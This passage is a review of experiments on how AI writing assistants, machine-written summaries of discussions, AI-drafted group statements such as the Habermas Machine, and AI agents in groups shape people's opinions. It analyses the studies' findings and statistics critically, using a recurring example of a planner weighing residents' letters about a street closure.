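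Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary drafting in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then drafted another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant edited the draft until it reflected their opinion.

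Writers changed the AI's draft only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Saving effort cannot easily explain that preference, since they had already written a paragraph. In about half of these cases, they said the AI's version reflected their opinion better than their own words.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were written with AI. They rated writers as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, when the writers had used AI. Most writers disliked the idea of AI making their politics look more extreme. But when the researchers warned some of a new group of 669 writers about such effects, the warnings did not reliably change how often they edited the draft or preferred it.

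Someone with strong opinions may express them weakly, and a better-written paragraph would give readers a truer picture of those opinions, so readers' impressions alone do not prove distortion. Comparing these impressions with the agreement ratings that writers gave at the start would help distinguish correction from exaggeration.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a change in nearly the opposite direction. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. Essays by heavy users were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. The results may differ because Röttger and colleagues' models always received the writer's position, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a whole essay may never state one. The 27 heavy users also chose how much to use the chatbot, so they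 may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

These two studies show that unslanted assistance can change the opinions a text expresses. The evidence that writers' private opinions also change still comes from studies of deliberately slanted assistants.

### Whose text is it?

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. AI assistance tends to weaken this feeling. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) cites work suggesting that people who receive more suggestions write less and feel less ownership of the result.

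People may put their name to AI-generated text even when they don't feel it belongs to them. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, had 30 people produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited an AI text for another, chose a third from several AI texts and used an AI text unchanged for the fourth. They mostly felt that the AI-generated texts should belong to the AI. But when they published the cards on a website, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field for each kind of AI-generated card. The researchers call this gap the AI ghostwriter effect.

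The size of the gap depended heavily on the form. In a second study, 96 people chose the author from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of them credited the AI. Many people in the first study may not have thought of naming a piece of software in an empty box. Signing a postcard is also a weak claim to authorship, since people routinely sign cards with a printed greeting. When the researchers attributed the text to a human ghostwriter called Sasha, 79 of the 96 gave credit. (Draxler and colleagues report a test statistic of 31.92 for the difference between 71 and 79, but those counts allow a value of 8 at most.)

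People can know that a machine wrote the words and still not know where the opinion came from. The postcard writers knew who had written what. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed also knew which sentences they had accepted, but felt in control because they could always delete them. One interviewee denied any influence, citing the suggestions they had rejected. The planner could likewise tell a colleague that software drafted her memo and still be sure that the view of the residents in it was her own.

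If suggestions change writers' private opinions through self-perception, the effect might be weaker when writers feel little ownership of the text. A memo drafted entirely by a machine would then change the planner's mind less than one she wrote herself with a few suggestions. Researchers could test this by measuring writers' sense of ownership and their later opinions in the same experiment.

### Would the new opinions last?

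The results are unlikely to be due to demand effects, in which participants answer as they think the researchers want. Only about 14% of participants in the social media experiment guessed that it might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. For this group to account for the whole ten-point difference, about seven in ten of them would have had to change their answers to please the researchers. The later surveys also included unrelated questions, which helped hide their purpose.

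A wish to seem consistent is harder to rule out. Someone who has just written five sentences praising social media may feel awkward criticising it a few minutes later, even in a private survey. The weeks-long gap in the second 2026 experiment came before the writing, so it does not solve this problem. Dolan notes that the research measured only short-term effects.

How long the shift lasts probably depends on its cause, which Williams-Ceci told Dolan the experiments could not identify. She mentioned cognitive dissonance, self-perception and "biased scanning", in which the suggested arguments are easier to bring to mind, as possible causes. If the cause is biased scanning, the shift should fade as people remember other arguments. If it is self-perception, in which people infer their opinions from their own writing, the shift could return whenever they reread that writing. Researchers could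 test this by surveying the same people a month later, after giving half of them their old essays to read.

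## Experiments on showing people what others think

A summary of 300 letters reports what other people think, so it can exert both informational influence (the residents may be right) and normative influence (the planner may not want to stand apart from them). Participants in the co-writing experiments, by contrast, were not told that others shared the assistant's opinions. Psychologists studied both kinds of influence long before software could write such a summary, and their experiments show how strongly other people's opinions influence us when no machine is involved.

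### A wrong majority and a false vote

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of a line after hearing six others give their answers. Asch had told the six to answer wrongly. According to *The power of social influence*, which reports a later replication, 35% of participants on average followed the group even when its answer was obviously wrong.

Much of this influence was normative, since Asch found that people conformed far less when they could write their answers privately. Participants also made only about a quarter as many errors when one of the six gave the right answer. But some who yielded told him they had assumed their own eyes were at fault, so the influence was partly informational even on a task this easy. Asch measured what people said in front of others, and *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* notes that the reasons they gave for yielding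 limit what his results can reveal about private opinion.

Some evidence suggests that a majority can change private opinions too. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* cites Levitan and Verhulst, who found that people's political attitudes stayed changed after they had met a group unanimously opposed to them, although nobody had discussed the issue. If people had only wanted to fit in, the change should have weakened once the group had gone. The same paper describes an early experiment by Kenneth Hardy on attitudes to divorce, in which six confederates gave their opinions and their reasons for them. Giving reasons is closer to what a summary of letters does, but it mixes conformity with ordinary persuasion.

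*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested a much weaker signal than the opinions of six people in a room, a single up or down vote on a comment on a news site. Over five months and across 101,281 comments, the researchers gave some new comments a false upvote, gave others a false downvote and left the rest alone. Aral told MIT News that they had to assign the votes at random because it is otherwise hard to tell a good comment from a lucky one.

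A false upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. The 32% is a relative increase, so if five in a hundred readers would have upvoted a comment anyway, between six and seven would do so after a false upvote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the result path dependence, meaning that a comment's final score depends partly on who happened to vote first. Some of the increase came from higher turnout rather than changed opinions, because the false votes also led more people to vote and most votes on the site were positive.

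Readers tended to correct a false downvote rather than add to it. Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite with product reviews, where negative summaries moved ratings more than positive ones. This may be because a reader loses nothing by correcting an unfair downvote, while a shopper who ignores a negative summary may buy a bad product.

### What a group loses when everyone reads the same summary

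Following other people often makes an individual more accurate, but it can make the group less accurate because members' mistakes become more alike. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* states the usual condition for a good group average: individual errors must be independent and fall symmetrically around the right answer, so that they cancel out.

Suppose six planners each sample the letters and estimate that 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of them support the closure. The true figure is 42%. The planners are wrong by 15 points on average, but the mean of their estimates is 45%, which is wrong by only three. Each planner then sees the mean and moves halfway towards it. Their average error falls to about eight points, and their estimates span 25 points instead of 50, so a manager would think the group had become much surer of its answer. But the group's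 mean is still 45%, so it is no more accurate than before.

If the true figure is 65%, seeing the mean does more harm. One of the original estimates was above 65%, but after everyone moves halfway to the mean, the highest estimate is 57.5%, and anyone who looked at the range would rule out the right answer.

Jan Lorenz and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2011, when they had students estimate facts about Swiss geography and crime several times. Those who saw the others' estimates between rounds drew closer together and became more confident, without a matching gain in the group's accuracy. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* likewise says that when groups start with a shared bias, their answers cluster around the wrong value and give the impression of agreement.

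Seeing other people's estimates can make individuals more accurate, but most of the gain comes right away. In a guessing game reported in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. Their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they saw the others' estimates, then to 9.8 in the next round. Group estimates sometimes improve too. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the research as conflicting, with several experiments in which social influence improved both group and individual estimates. This could happen if, for example, the people who know least change their estimates the most.

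With a yes-or-no question, the cost is easier to calculate. Suppose five planners vote on whether most of the letters support the closure. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five planners judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If all five instead adopt the answer of a summary that is right 80% of the time, each planner improves by ten percentage points. But their votes are now always identical, so the majority is right only 80% of the time.

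Each planner is acting reasonably, because someone who must choose between her own judgment, which is right 70% of the time, and a summary that is right 80% of the time should choose the summary. The loss appears only when the planners' votes are counted together. Copying also makes it harder to tell when the group is wrong. When five planners judge independently and all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time, whereas five who copy the summary always agree and are right only 80% of the time.

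The group can do better than 84% if it uses the summary later. A three-to-two majority among independent planners is right only 70% of the time, so the summary is the better guide to those cases. A four-to-one majority is right 93% of the time and should stand. If the planners vote first and consult the summary only to settle three-to-two splits, the group is right 88% of the time, provided that the summary's errors are independent of theirs:

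| Procedure | Each planner is right | The group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent votes | 70% | 84% |
| Everyone adopts the summary | 80% | 80% |
| Each planner follows the summary half the time | 75% | 83% |
| Independent votes, with the summary settling 3–2 splits | 70% | 88% |

Real planners' errors are correlated because planners read the same letters, work for the same department and probably share some assumptions about residents. The more their errors overlap, the less a vote improves on one person's opinion, and with enough overlap the group would do better to adopt the summary than to vote.

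The planners' motives don't change this arithmetic. *A normative theory of luck* explains that informational and normative influence can each undermine the wisdom of the crowd. The remedy, however, does depend on the motives. A secret ballot would bring back the votes of planners who had agreed with the summary only to avoid an argument, but not the votes of those who believed it.

### Percentages and narratives

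Software can report what a group thinks as a number ("80% support the closure") or in words ("Many residents welcome quieter streets, while others worry about deliveries"). It can also draft a statement for the group to endorse. Some forums announce a majority verdict while people are still commenting. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) analysed 4,695 threads where this happened.

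Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, compared numerical and narrative summaries of online discussions. Their 144 participants read simulated discussion threads on political topics, some civil and some toxic. Participants conformed to the majority more when they saw what percentage of commenters agreed and disagreed than when they read only the comments. Narrative summaries made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, and participants who read them changed their opinions less.

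According to CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives*, an apparently machine-written review of the paper, GPT-4.5 wrote the comments, which took strong positions for or against the topic, and participants saw the summary before reading them. The summaries had no significant effect on participants' willingness to join the discussion, but the tone of the thread did.

The result for percentages is puzzling because someone who has read twenty comments, sixteen of them on one side, could have worked out the figure of 80% herself. She may not have been counting and thought the split was closer to even, in which case the figure corrected her. Perhaps she knew roughly how the comments divided, but seeing a number made it more uncomfortable to be in the minority. Or the figure may have repeated the majority's case, as the overviews on Xu and colleagues' search pages did. Asking people to guess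 the split just before they see it would help to separate these explanations, because if the figure still influenced people who had guessed correctly, it could not have done so by correcting them.

Normative influence was probably weak, because the commenters did not exist and participants had no reason to expect to deal with them again. People may still like to be in the majority when nobody is watching, but informational influence seems more likely to explain most of the effect. If so, participants gave the figure too much weight. A model had written the comments to fit the experiment, so the size of the majority was no evidence of either position's merits, but participants would have needed to know this to discount it. On a real site, the figure would carry some information, but less than it appears to, because people who comment on politics differ from people who don't.

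A percentage can also be wrong, because the model that produces it has to label each comment as agreeing or disagreeing and can mislabel some. If 80% of comments support a proposal and the model mislabels 8% of the comments on each side, it will report about 75% support. Random labelling errors of this kind always move a lopsided split towards 50%.

A narrative summary can create false balance, misleading readers about how many people hold each view, even when every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose 240 letters from residents support a street closure and 60 oppose it, and the summary reports that some residents welcome quieter streets while others fear losing access. That sentence would be equally true if the split were 150 to 150, or 60 to 240. A reader who assumes that each side gets space in proportion to its numbers will conclude that residents are evenly divided.

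The smaller change in opinion after narrative summaries may not have been a bad thing. Readers of narratives had a less accurate picture of the thread but kept more of their own views, so they would count as the less biased group in a study that measured only conformity. False balance is plainly an error for the planner, because her job is to tell the council what residents think. It does less harm to a resident who is making up her own mind. It may even help her if she is in the minority, because Asch's results suggest that seeing one other person on her side would make it much easier to keep her view.

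### How summaries change the comments people write

People who read a summary of a discussion may then join it, adding comments that later readers see and later summaries include. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two preregistered experiments in simulated social media environments where participants could interact. AI summaries raised the quality of participants' comments without systematically making them more toxic or more negative. The summaries also reduced engagement with the threads, and participants' comments were closer in meaning to the summary.

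Heseltine and colleagues conclude that the summaries act as "informational anchors". The similarity could also arise because people who had read a summary understood the thread better and wrote more relevant comments, which would resemble any good summary of it. Comparing the comments with an equally accurate summary that participants had not seen would distinguish these explanations. If the comments were just as close to the unseen summary, participants had learned what the discussion was about. Greater similarity to the summary they had read would mean that its wording or choice of points had shaped what they wrote.

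Similarity of meaning is also a poor guide to agreement, because a comment that rebuts a summary point by point will be very close to it. Some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed stayed on a suggestion's topic because they were arguing against it. The result therefore belongs to the second level of adoption, expressing a view, and may reflect the topic people chose more than the position they took. Normative influence could also play a part. If a summary lists three issues, a commenter who raises a fourth may feel she is changing the subject.

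This could matter a great deal for the forty residents who need a car at the door. Suppose the council publishes a summary of the first 300 letters that leaves them out, then invites more letters. Later writers will have less reason to mention those residents, and an accurate summary of the second batch could state that hardly anyone raised the problem.

Summaries might draw more people into a discussion, however. Peters and Ziegele (2026), in *Through aggregation to deliberation?*, showed 643 people in Germany a mock social media post about legalising cannabis, followed by 40 comments adapted from a real Facebook discussion. About half of them also saw a summary above the comments, compiled from the discussion, which listed six arguments, six facts or seven opinions. The lists covered both sides. Afterwards, participants took a short knowledge test, rated how informed and how overloaded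 they felt, and had the chance to write a comment of their own. The baselines in the last two rows below follow from the paper's regression coefficients:

| Measure | Without a summary | Change with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling overloaded (1 to 7) | 3.43 | −0.21 |
| Feeling informed (1 to 7) | 3.79 | +0.30 |
| Knowledge test (0 to 5) | 3.21 | +0.35 |
| Willingness to comment (0 to 10) | about 2.2 | +0.55 |
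| Quality of comments (0 to 4) | about 1.2 | about +0.06 |

Peters and Ziegele describe these effects as small, and some are less impressive than they look. The improvement on the test came almost entirely from the summaries of facts, which contained several of the answers. People who read the fact summaries scored 4.06, compared with 3.40 for the summaries of arguments and 3.20 for the summaries of opinions. Excluding the fact summaries reduces the gain from 0.35 to about 0.09.

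Readers of the argument summaries felt better informed by about 0.4 points, but their test scores rose by only 0.2, which could easily be chance. Peters and Ziegele discuss the risk of an "illusion of knowing", in which people mistake a text that is easy to read for one they have learned from. They point out that people who felt better informed also wrote better comments, but this offers little reassurance because those people may already have known more about cannabis.

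The paper also overstates how much feeling informed explains people's greater willingness to comment. It describes the effect as "fully transmitted" by feeling informed, because the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant. But feeling informed accounts for only 0.27 of the 0.55 points, and the lack of significance does not show that the remaining 0.28 is zero.

Heseltine and colleagues found less engagement, but the two experiments measured different things. Peters and Ziegele asked people how likely they would be to comment, and then invited everyone to do so. Stated willingness rose with a summary, but actual commenting apparently didn't. Overall, 86% posted something, and the share who left a usable comment did not differ significantly between those with and without a summary. People also reported reading about as many comments with a summary as without one, but they had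 to stay on the page for at least 45 seconds and had little else to do there, whereas on a real site they could read the summary and leave.

Govers and colleagues displayed percentages, but the German summaries gave no counts, so readers had no majority to conform to. Peters and Ziegele asked for people's opinions on cannabis only before the reading, so their experiment cannot show whether a list of opinions changes minds less than a percentage does. It does show that people easily overlook a summary, since 27% of those who had one on the page said there had been none. Of those without a summary, 22% said they had seen one. Someone who doesn't remember seeing a summary is unlikely to name it later as the source of an opinion, though Peters and Ziegele did not test this.

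### When a true majority figure helps

If the summary is right and 80% of the letters support the closure, a planner who had guessed 50% should raise her estimate to 80%. Whether she should also think better of the closure itself depends on what the residents could have known.

If the council has asked a planner what letter-writers want, the 80% figure answers the question, and accepting it is not a bias. If the question is whether vans already block the pavement every morning, the residents' reports are evidence because each resident has seen the street independently. That evidence is much weaker if most of them copied the claim from one campaign leaflet, just as five planners who copy one summary count as one. If the question is whether the council has a duty to keep the street open to people who cannot walk far, the number of residents on either side has little bearing on the answer, and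 a planner who changes her mind because of the 80% figure is probably responding to pressure.

People often misjudge what others think, and correcting the mistake can reduce the pressure to conform. In an experiment published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Those who learned the true level of support became more willing to help their wives look for work. The figure made it easier for them to act on a view they already held, but a researcher who recorded only their behaviour would have counted this as conformity to a majority.

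The same figure can affect two people in opposite ways. A resident who supports the closure but thought she was alone may finally write to the council, while her neighbour, who opposes it, learns that he is outnumbered and decides not to write. The next batch of letters will then be more one-sided than the last, even though neither of them has changed their mind.

Researchers can separate correction from pressure only if they measure both what people believe and what they think others believe. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) includes both measures. Before and after a conversation with an AI, participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it. If a majority figure works by correcting a mistaken belief about others, people whose guesses were least accurate should change their ratings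 most, and people who guessed correctly should hardly change theirs. If it works by pressure, people who guessed correctly should also change their ratings, but by less when they answer anonymously. People who treat the majority view as evidence about the issue should change their ratings by the same amount whether or not they answer anonymously.

An accurate count of letters still covers only the people who wrote. The forty residents who cannot walk far are 13% of the letter-writers, so a summary could truthfully report that 87% of letters raise no problem with access. That figure corrects the impression that half the street is affected, but it also makes the forty look easy to outvote, even though the number of people without their difficulty does not affect whether they can reach their front doors.

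## Experiments on machine-drafted group statements

A group that has to act together often needs an agreed text. Suppose the council asks five residents for a joint paragraph about the street closure. Whoever drafts it chooses which points to present as shared and which as doubts. If a language model drafts it from the residents' opinions and they approve the result, any slant the model adds reaches the council under their names.

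*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested a system of this kind with 5,734 people in the UK. The team, based mainly at Google DeepMind, named the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

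### How the Habermas Machine works

Participants usually worked in groups of five and discussed three questions in about an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes and went through these steps:

1. Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and usually some reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
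3. A smaller model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the candidates. The system treats these predictions as votes and picks a winner. It repeats the procedure to produce several statements.
4. The participants rate and rank those statements, and a real vote decides which one goes forward.
5. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The system drafts revised statements from the critiques and the original paragraphs, and the participants rank these too.
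6. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The simulated vote in the third step tends to favour compromises. Suppose the model has drafted three statements for the five residents: A would close the street to all cars, B would close it but give permits to people who cannot walk far, and C would leave it open. The smaller model predicts that two residents rank them A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A. The fifth, who needs a car at the door, ranks them B, C, A. Only one resident ranks B first, but B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, the counting rule the system uses.

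That result depends on the model's prediction of how the fifth resident will rank the statements. If the model misreads her paragraph as support for a full closure and predicts A, B, C, then A wins and the permits are left out. The real vote can restore them only if B is also on the ballot, though the fifth resident can still ask for them in her critique.

### Against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, each with one member chosen at random to mediate. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their basic pay, but they were not professionals. In each round the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

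The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. A separate group of 155 raters also found them clearer, more informative and less like the personal opinion of their author.

The paper's summary also lists "perceived fairness" as an advantage, which overstates what these raters reported. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

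The comparison used only first drafts, so the machine did not benefit from critiques. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. They might have liked the text better just because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues had 245 more people write critiques and then rank statements, only some of which incorporated the critiques. People ranked those statements higher than the others.

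### How opinions moved

Participants rated their agreement with a position on each issue, such as "Taxes are too high", both before the first question and after the last. The researchers calculated each group's agreement as the gap between the percentages of members in favour and against. A group with four members in favour and one against scores 80 − 20, or 60 points.

This score rose by about eight points on average across the three main sets of groups, which had 1,692 members in total. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one switch in every five groups, or one person in 25. In the first set, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

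Far more people felt that their views had shifted. Participants reported moving closer to the group's view in 30% of rounds and not changing their view in 60%. Many presumably shifted without switching sides, which would not affect the score. In two thirds of rounds, participants chose the final group statement over their own first paragraph as the better expression of their current view. Some may have chosen it because it was better written, since they had written their own paragraphs in five minutes.

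Another 372 people read and rated one another's paragraphs instead of a group statement, and their agreement did not increase. Tessler and colleagues treat this as evidence that mediation achieves more than an unmediated exchange of views. But these participants could not answer one another, so the result does not show that a conversation would have failed. They also wrote no critiques, so they did less work on each question than the people who used the machine.

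When a group began divided, opinion drifted towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%. Random changes of mind would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a majority has more members to lose.

The statements themselves moved toward the minority view after revision. The researchers used a numerical representation of each text's meaning to place it on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much weight each side's paragraphs had in the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their paragraphs had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one.

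The critiques therefore seem to have helped the minority, but this measure covers only a statement's overall lean. A paragraph about the closure could become more hesitant without mentioning anyone who needs a car. The measure is also rough: the positions it assigned to participants' own paragraphs accounted for only 41% of the variation in their ratings. A minority may also lose members even as the statement moves toward its view, as happened here on average.

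Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

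When separate groups arrive at the same view, they may have found good reasons for it, or the model may have nudged them all the same way. The researchers found no significant link between how often a group's statements leaned towards a position and how many of its members moved to that position, but the estimate was positive and too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. A uniform left-wing slant would not explain everything, because support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%.

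### What the convergence shows

The simplest explanation for the convergence is that people learned from the other members' reasons. But those who only read one another's paragraphs did not converge, which is evidence against this explanation, though people may learn more from a well-organised statement than from four hasty paragraphs. The same result is evidence against simple conformity, since those readers could see which side most of the group was on. Conformity could still have played a part, because a statement that begins "We believe" presents a view as the group's position, and Govers and colleagues found that people conform more to a stated majority than to one they have to work out from comments.

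Vague wording could explain why people endorsed the statements. All five residents can accept that "access must remain fair for everyone" while disagreeing about whether any cars should enter the street. Vagueness is a less convincing explanation for changes in participants' ratings of a definite position. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because they consider the process fair, without fully sharing the view. Endorsement is therefore evidence of adoption at the second level, expressing a view. The private ratings come closer to showing adoption at the third level, but participants gave them at the end of the same session.

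Participants knew that an algorithm had produced the statements, and they may also have deferred to a text they took to be neutral because a machine wrote it. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, and they suggest that mediation itself matters more than who does it. But participants had also read the machine's statement in those rounds, so it may have contributed to the convergence.

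People who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the views others in their group had held at the start. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement allows people to change their perspective. It could equally mean that people who have come to agree with the group like its statement more.

Each explanation needs its own comparison group:

| Explanation | Comparison group that would test it | In the study? |
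|---|---|---|
| Learning from others' reasons | Reads and criticises the other members' paragraphs | Partly: they read and rated the paragraphs but wrote no critiques |
| Vague wording | Reads a version that commits the group to a definite policy | No |
| Deference to a neutral machine | Reads the same statement under a human mediator's name | No |
| Conformity to the group | Reads the same statement as the view of a different group | No |

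The human-mediator experiment does not fill the third gap, because it changed the author and the words together.

It is also unclear whether participants trusted the statements too much. In the main experiments, they knew the others' opinions only through the machine's text. As Jovchevski and colleagues define it, even the weak form of automation bias requires accessible contrary evidence, so participants could not show it when judging what the rest of the group thought. Each participant could notice when the machine left out her own point, which the critique step relies on, but not when it left out someone else's. Residents outside the group had no chance to object.

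### The critics and the authors' reply

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra accepts the statistical findings but objects to calling the process deliberation. He argues that people deliberate by facing one another's disagreements and emotions, and that through this friction they come to understand the values behind an opinion. The experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether people came to trust or respect those they disagreed with. Without that trust or respect, he thinks, a shared statement may be only a linguistic compromise that creates an illusion of consensus.

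His argument about neutrality is more relevant to automation bias. If people believe a machine's statement is fairer than a person's, they may examine it less closely and overlook the political choices in its design. He calls for research on whether people judge identical statements differently when they come from an AI rather than a human mediator, which is the third comparison in the table.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation loses nonverbal cues and the chance to build relationships, and that the system cannot check facts or keep people on topic. They want the system to be part of a larger process that selects participants carefully. But they also see advantages in keeping people apart, because nobody can dominate the discussion and people feel less pressure to give a socially acceptable answer. Human mediators can also bring biases of their own.

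How much the missing relationships matter depends on what the group statement is for. Neighbours who will share a street for twenty years may need to understand one another more than they need an agreed statement, while a statement may be enough for delegates who have already argued for a week. The neutrality objection applies in both cases, and the existing evidence cannot settle it.

### When machines join the group

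Language models can also take part in a group as ordinary members, without the defined role of a drafting system. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied this with a 24-player game. Everyone saw the same abstract shape and described it in one English sentence. The software then showed each player a randomly chosen partner's sentence and scored how similar the two were. After 40 rounds with changing partners, the players usually had roughly the same description.

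The human players earned more when their sentences matched. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many. The researchers varied the number of agents and measured the average similarity of the final descriptions, where 1 means the same meaning:

| AI agents | Humans | Similarity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | about 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | about 0.59 |
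| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree, a moderate number hinders agreement, and a large majority restores it, but the group then adopts the agents' way of describing things. With three agents, the shared description was of something like a sitting rabbit, whereas with 18 it was a list of triangles and squares.

The number of participants implies that each row describes a single session, so chance could explain much of the pattern. One player who sees a rabbit early can influence a whole game, and the players influence one another throughout, so 24 players do not provide 24 independent results. Two further sessions with eight agents offer some support for the dip. The researchers told the agents either to imitate their partners or to keep to their own wording, and neither version produced significantly more agreement than the original. But a session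 with eight agents running on a weaker model reached 0.73. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model's inconsistent descriptions, though chance could also explain it.

The agents had more influence over the vocabulary than their numbers would suggest, but less than one figure in the paper implies. The paper reports that when a third of the players were agents, they contributed "60.7% of the final words". This score is adjusted for group size, so 50% means that an agent and a human contributed equally. A score of 60.7% means that, soon after the surviving words first appeared, each agent used them about one and a half times as often as each human did. Because there were half as many agents as humans, the agents' raw share was roughly 44%.

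The six people who had played with 18 agents adopted the agents' way of describing the shape but didn't much like it. In a questionnaire afterwards, they agreed less with the group's final description than the 21 people who had played with three agents. Across all possible pairs of one person from each session, the person who had played with three agents reported more agreement in about 87% of pairs, counting ties as half.

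They had a good reason to adopt it, because they earned money by matching a partner. They acted on the view, which is the first level of adoption, but showed little sign of the third. Their behavior is not evidence of automation bias, since an abstract shape has no correct description and copying the majority was the sensible strategy. The participants were students at Chinese universities. They wrote in English, presumably a second language for most of them, so fluent machine sentences may have been more attractive to copy.

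The agents' similarity before the game began is more worrying for a public consultation. They ran on the same model and produced similar first descriptions, whereas people's first descriptions varied more. If 18 such agents post comments about the street closure, a reader may mistake them for 18 independent residents, although their agreement means as little as agreement among letters copied from one leaflet.

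### Reflection and missing views

A model can also help a group without drafting anything. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a policy in groups of three by live text chat. The topics were public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and police use of live facial recognition.

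Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. It was instructed to stay neutral and not to press for a conclusion. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, according to a standard index that rewards justified arguments and respect for counterarguments. About 62% of them scored above the median group that had watched the video. (The same language model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and against human judgments of 108 messages.)

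Opinions within the groups also converged during the discussion. On a seven-point scale, the distance between the two most extreme members shrank by 0.37 points in groups that had watched the video, 0.45 in those that had written alone and 0.56 in those that had used the chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may prepare people to build a deeper consensus, but the main text reports no test of whether these three figures differ. The significance level for the video groups implies a standard error of about 0.14 points. If the chatbot groups' figure is about as precise, the 0.19-point difference between the two has a standard error of about 0.2 and could easily be chance.

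The measurement also starts after the reflection, so if solitary writing or the chatbot had already pushed members apart, the discussion would have had more distance to close. This may have happened with solitary writing, which left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

In all three conditions, participants became more opposed to facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements, and their views on broadcasting stayed about the same. The chatbot had no detectable effect on the direction in which people moved, and it did not change how far they moved in total. However, more of its users moved early. Before the discussion, 30% of chatbot users revised their rating, compared with 17% of those who watched the video, and the video watchers caught up during the discussion. This is reassuring evidence that a chatbot with strict instructions to stay neutral does not steer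 people's views, though the experiment could have missed a small push in one direction.

The video groups had no mediator and no preparation, yet their opinions still drew closer once members could answer one another. This also helps with interpreting the Habermas Machine results, because it suggests that reading four paragraphs in silence is a poor stand-in for a discussion without AI. Li and colleagues used a different measure from Tessler and colleagues, on different topics, so the effect sizes are not comparable.

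Convergence can be a bad sign when the members of a group already lean the same way. Discussion often pushes such groups towards a more extreme version of their starting view, partly because members hear many arguments for it and few against. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of AI facilitator against this tendency at Delft University of Technology. One summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. The other used profiles built from a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people to identify a viewpoint missing from the group, then argued for it with evidence.

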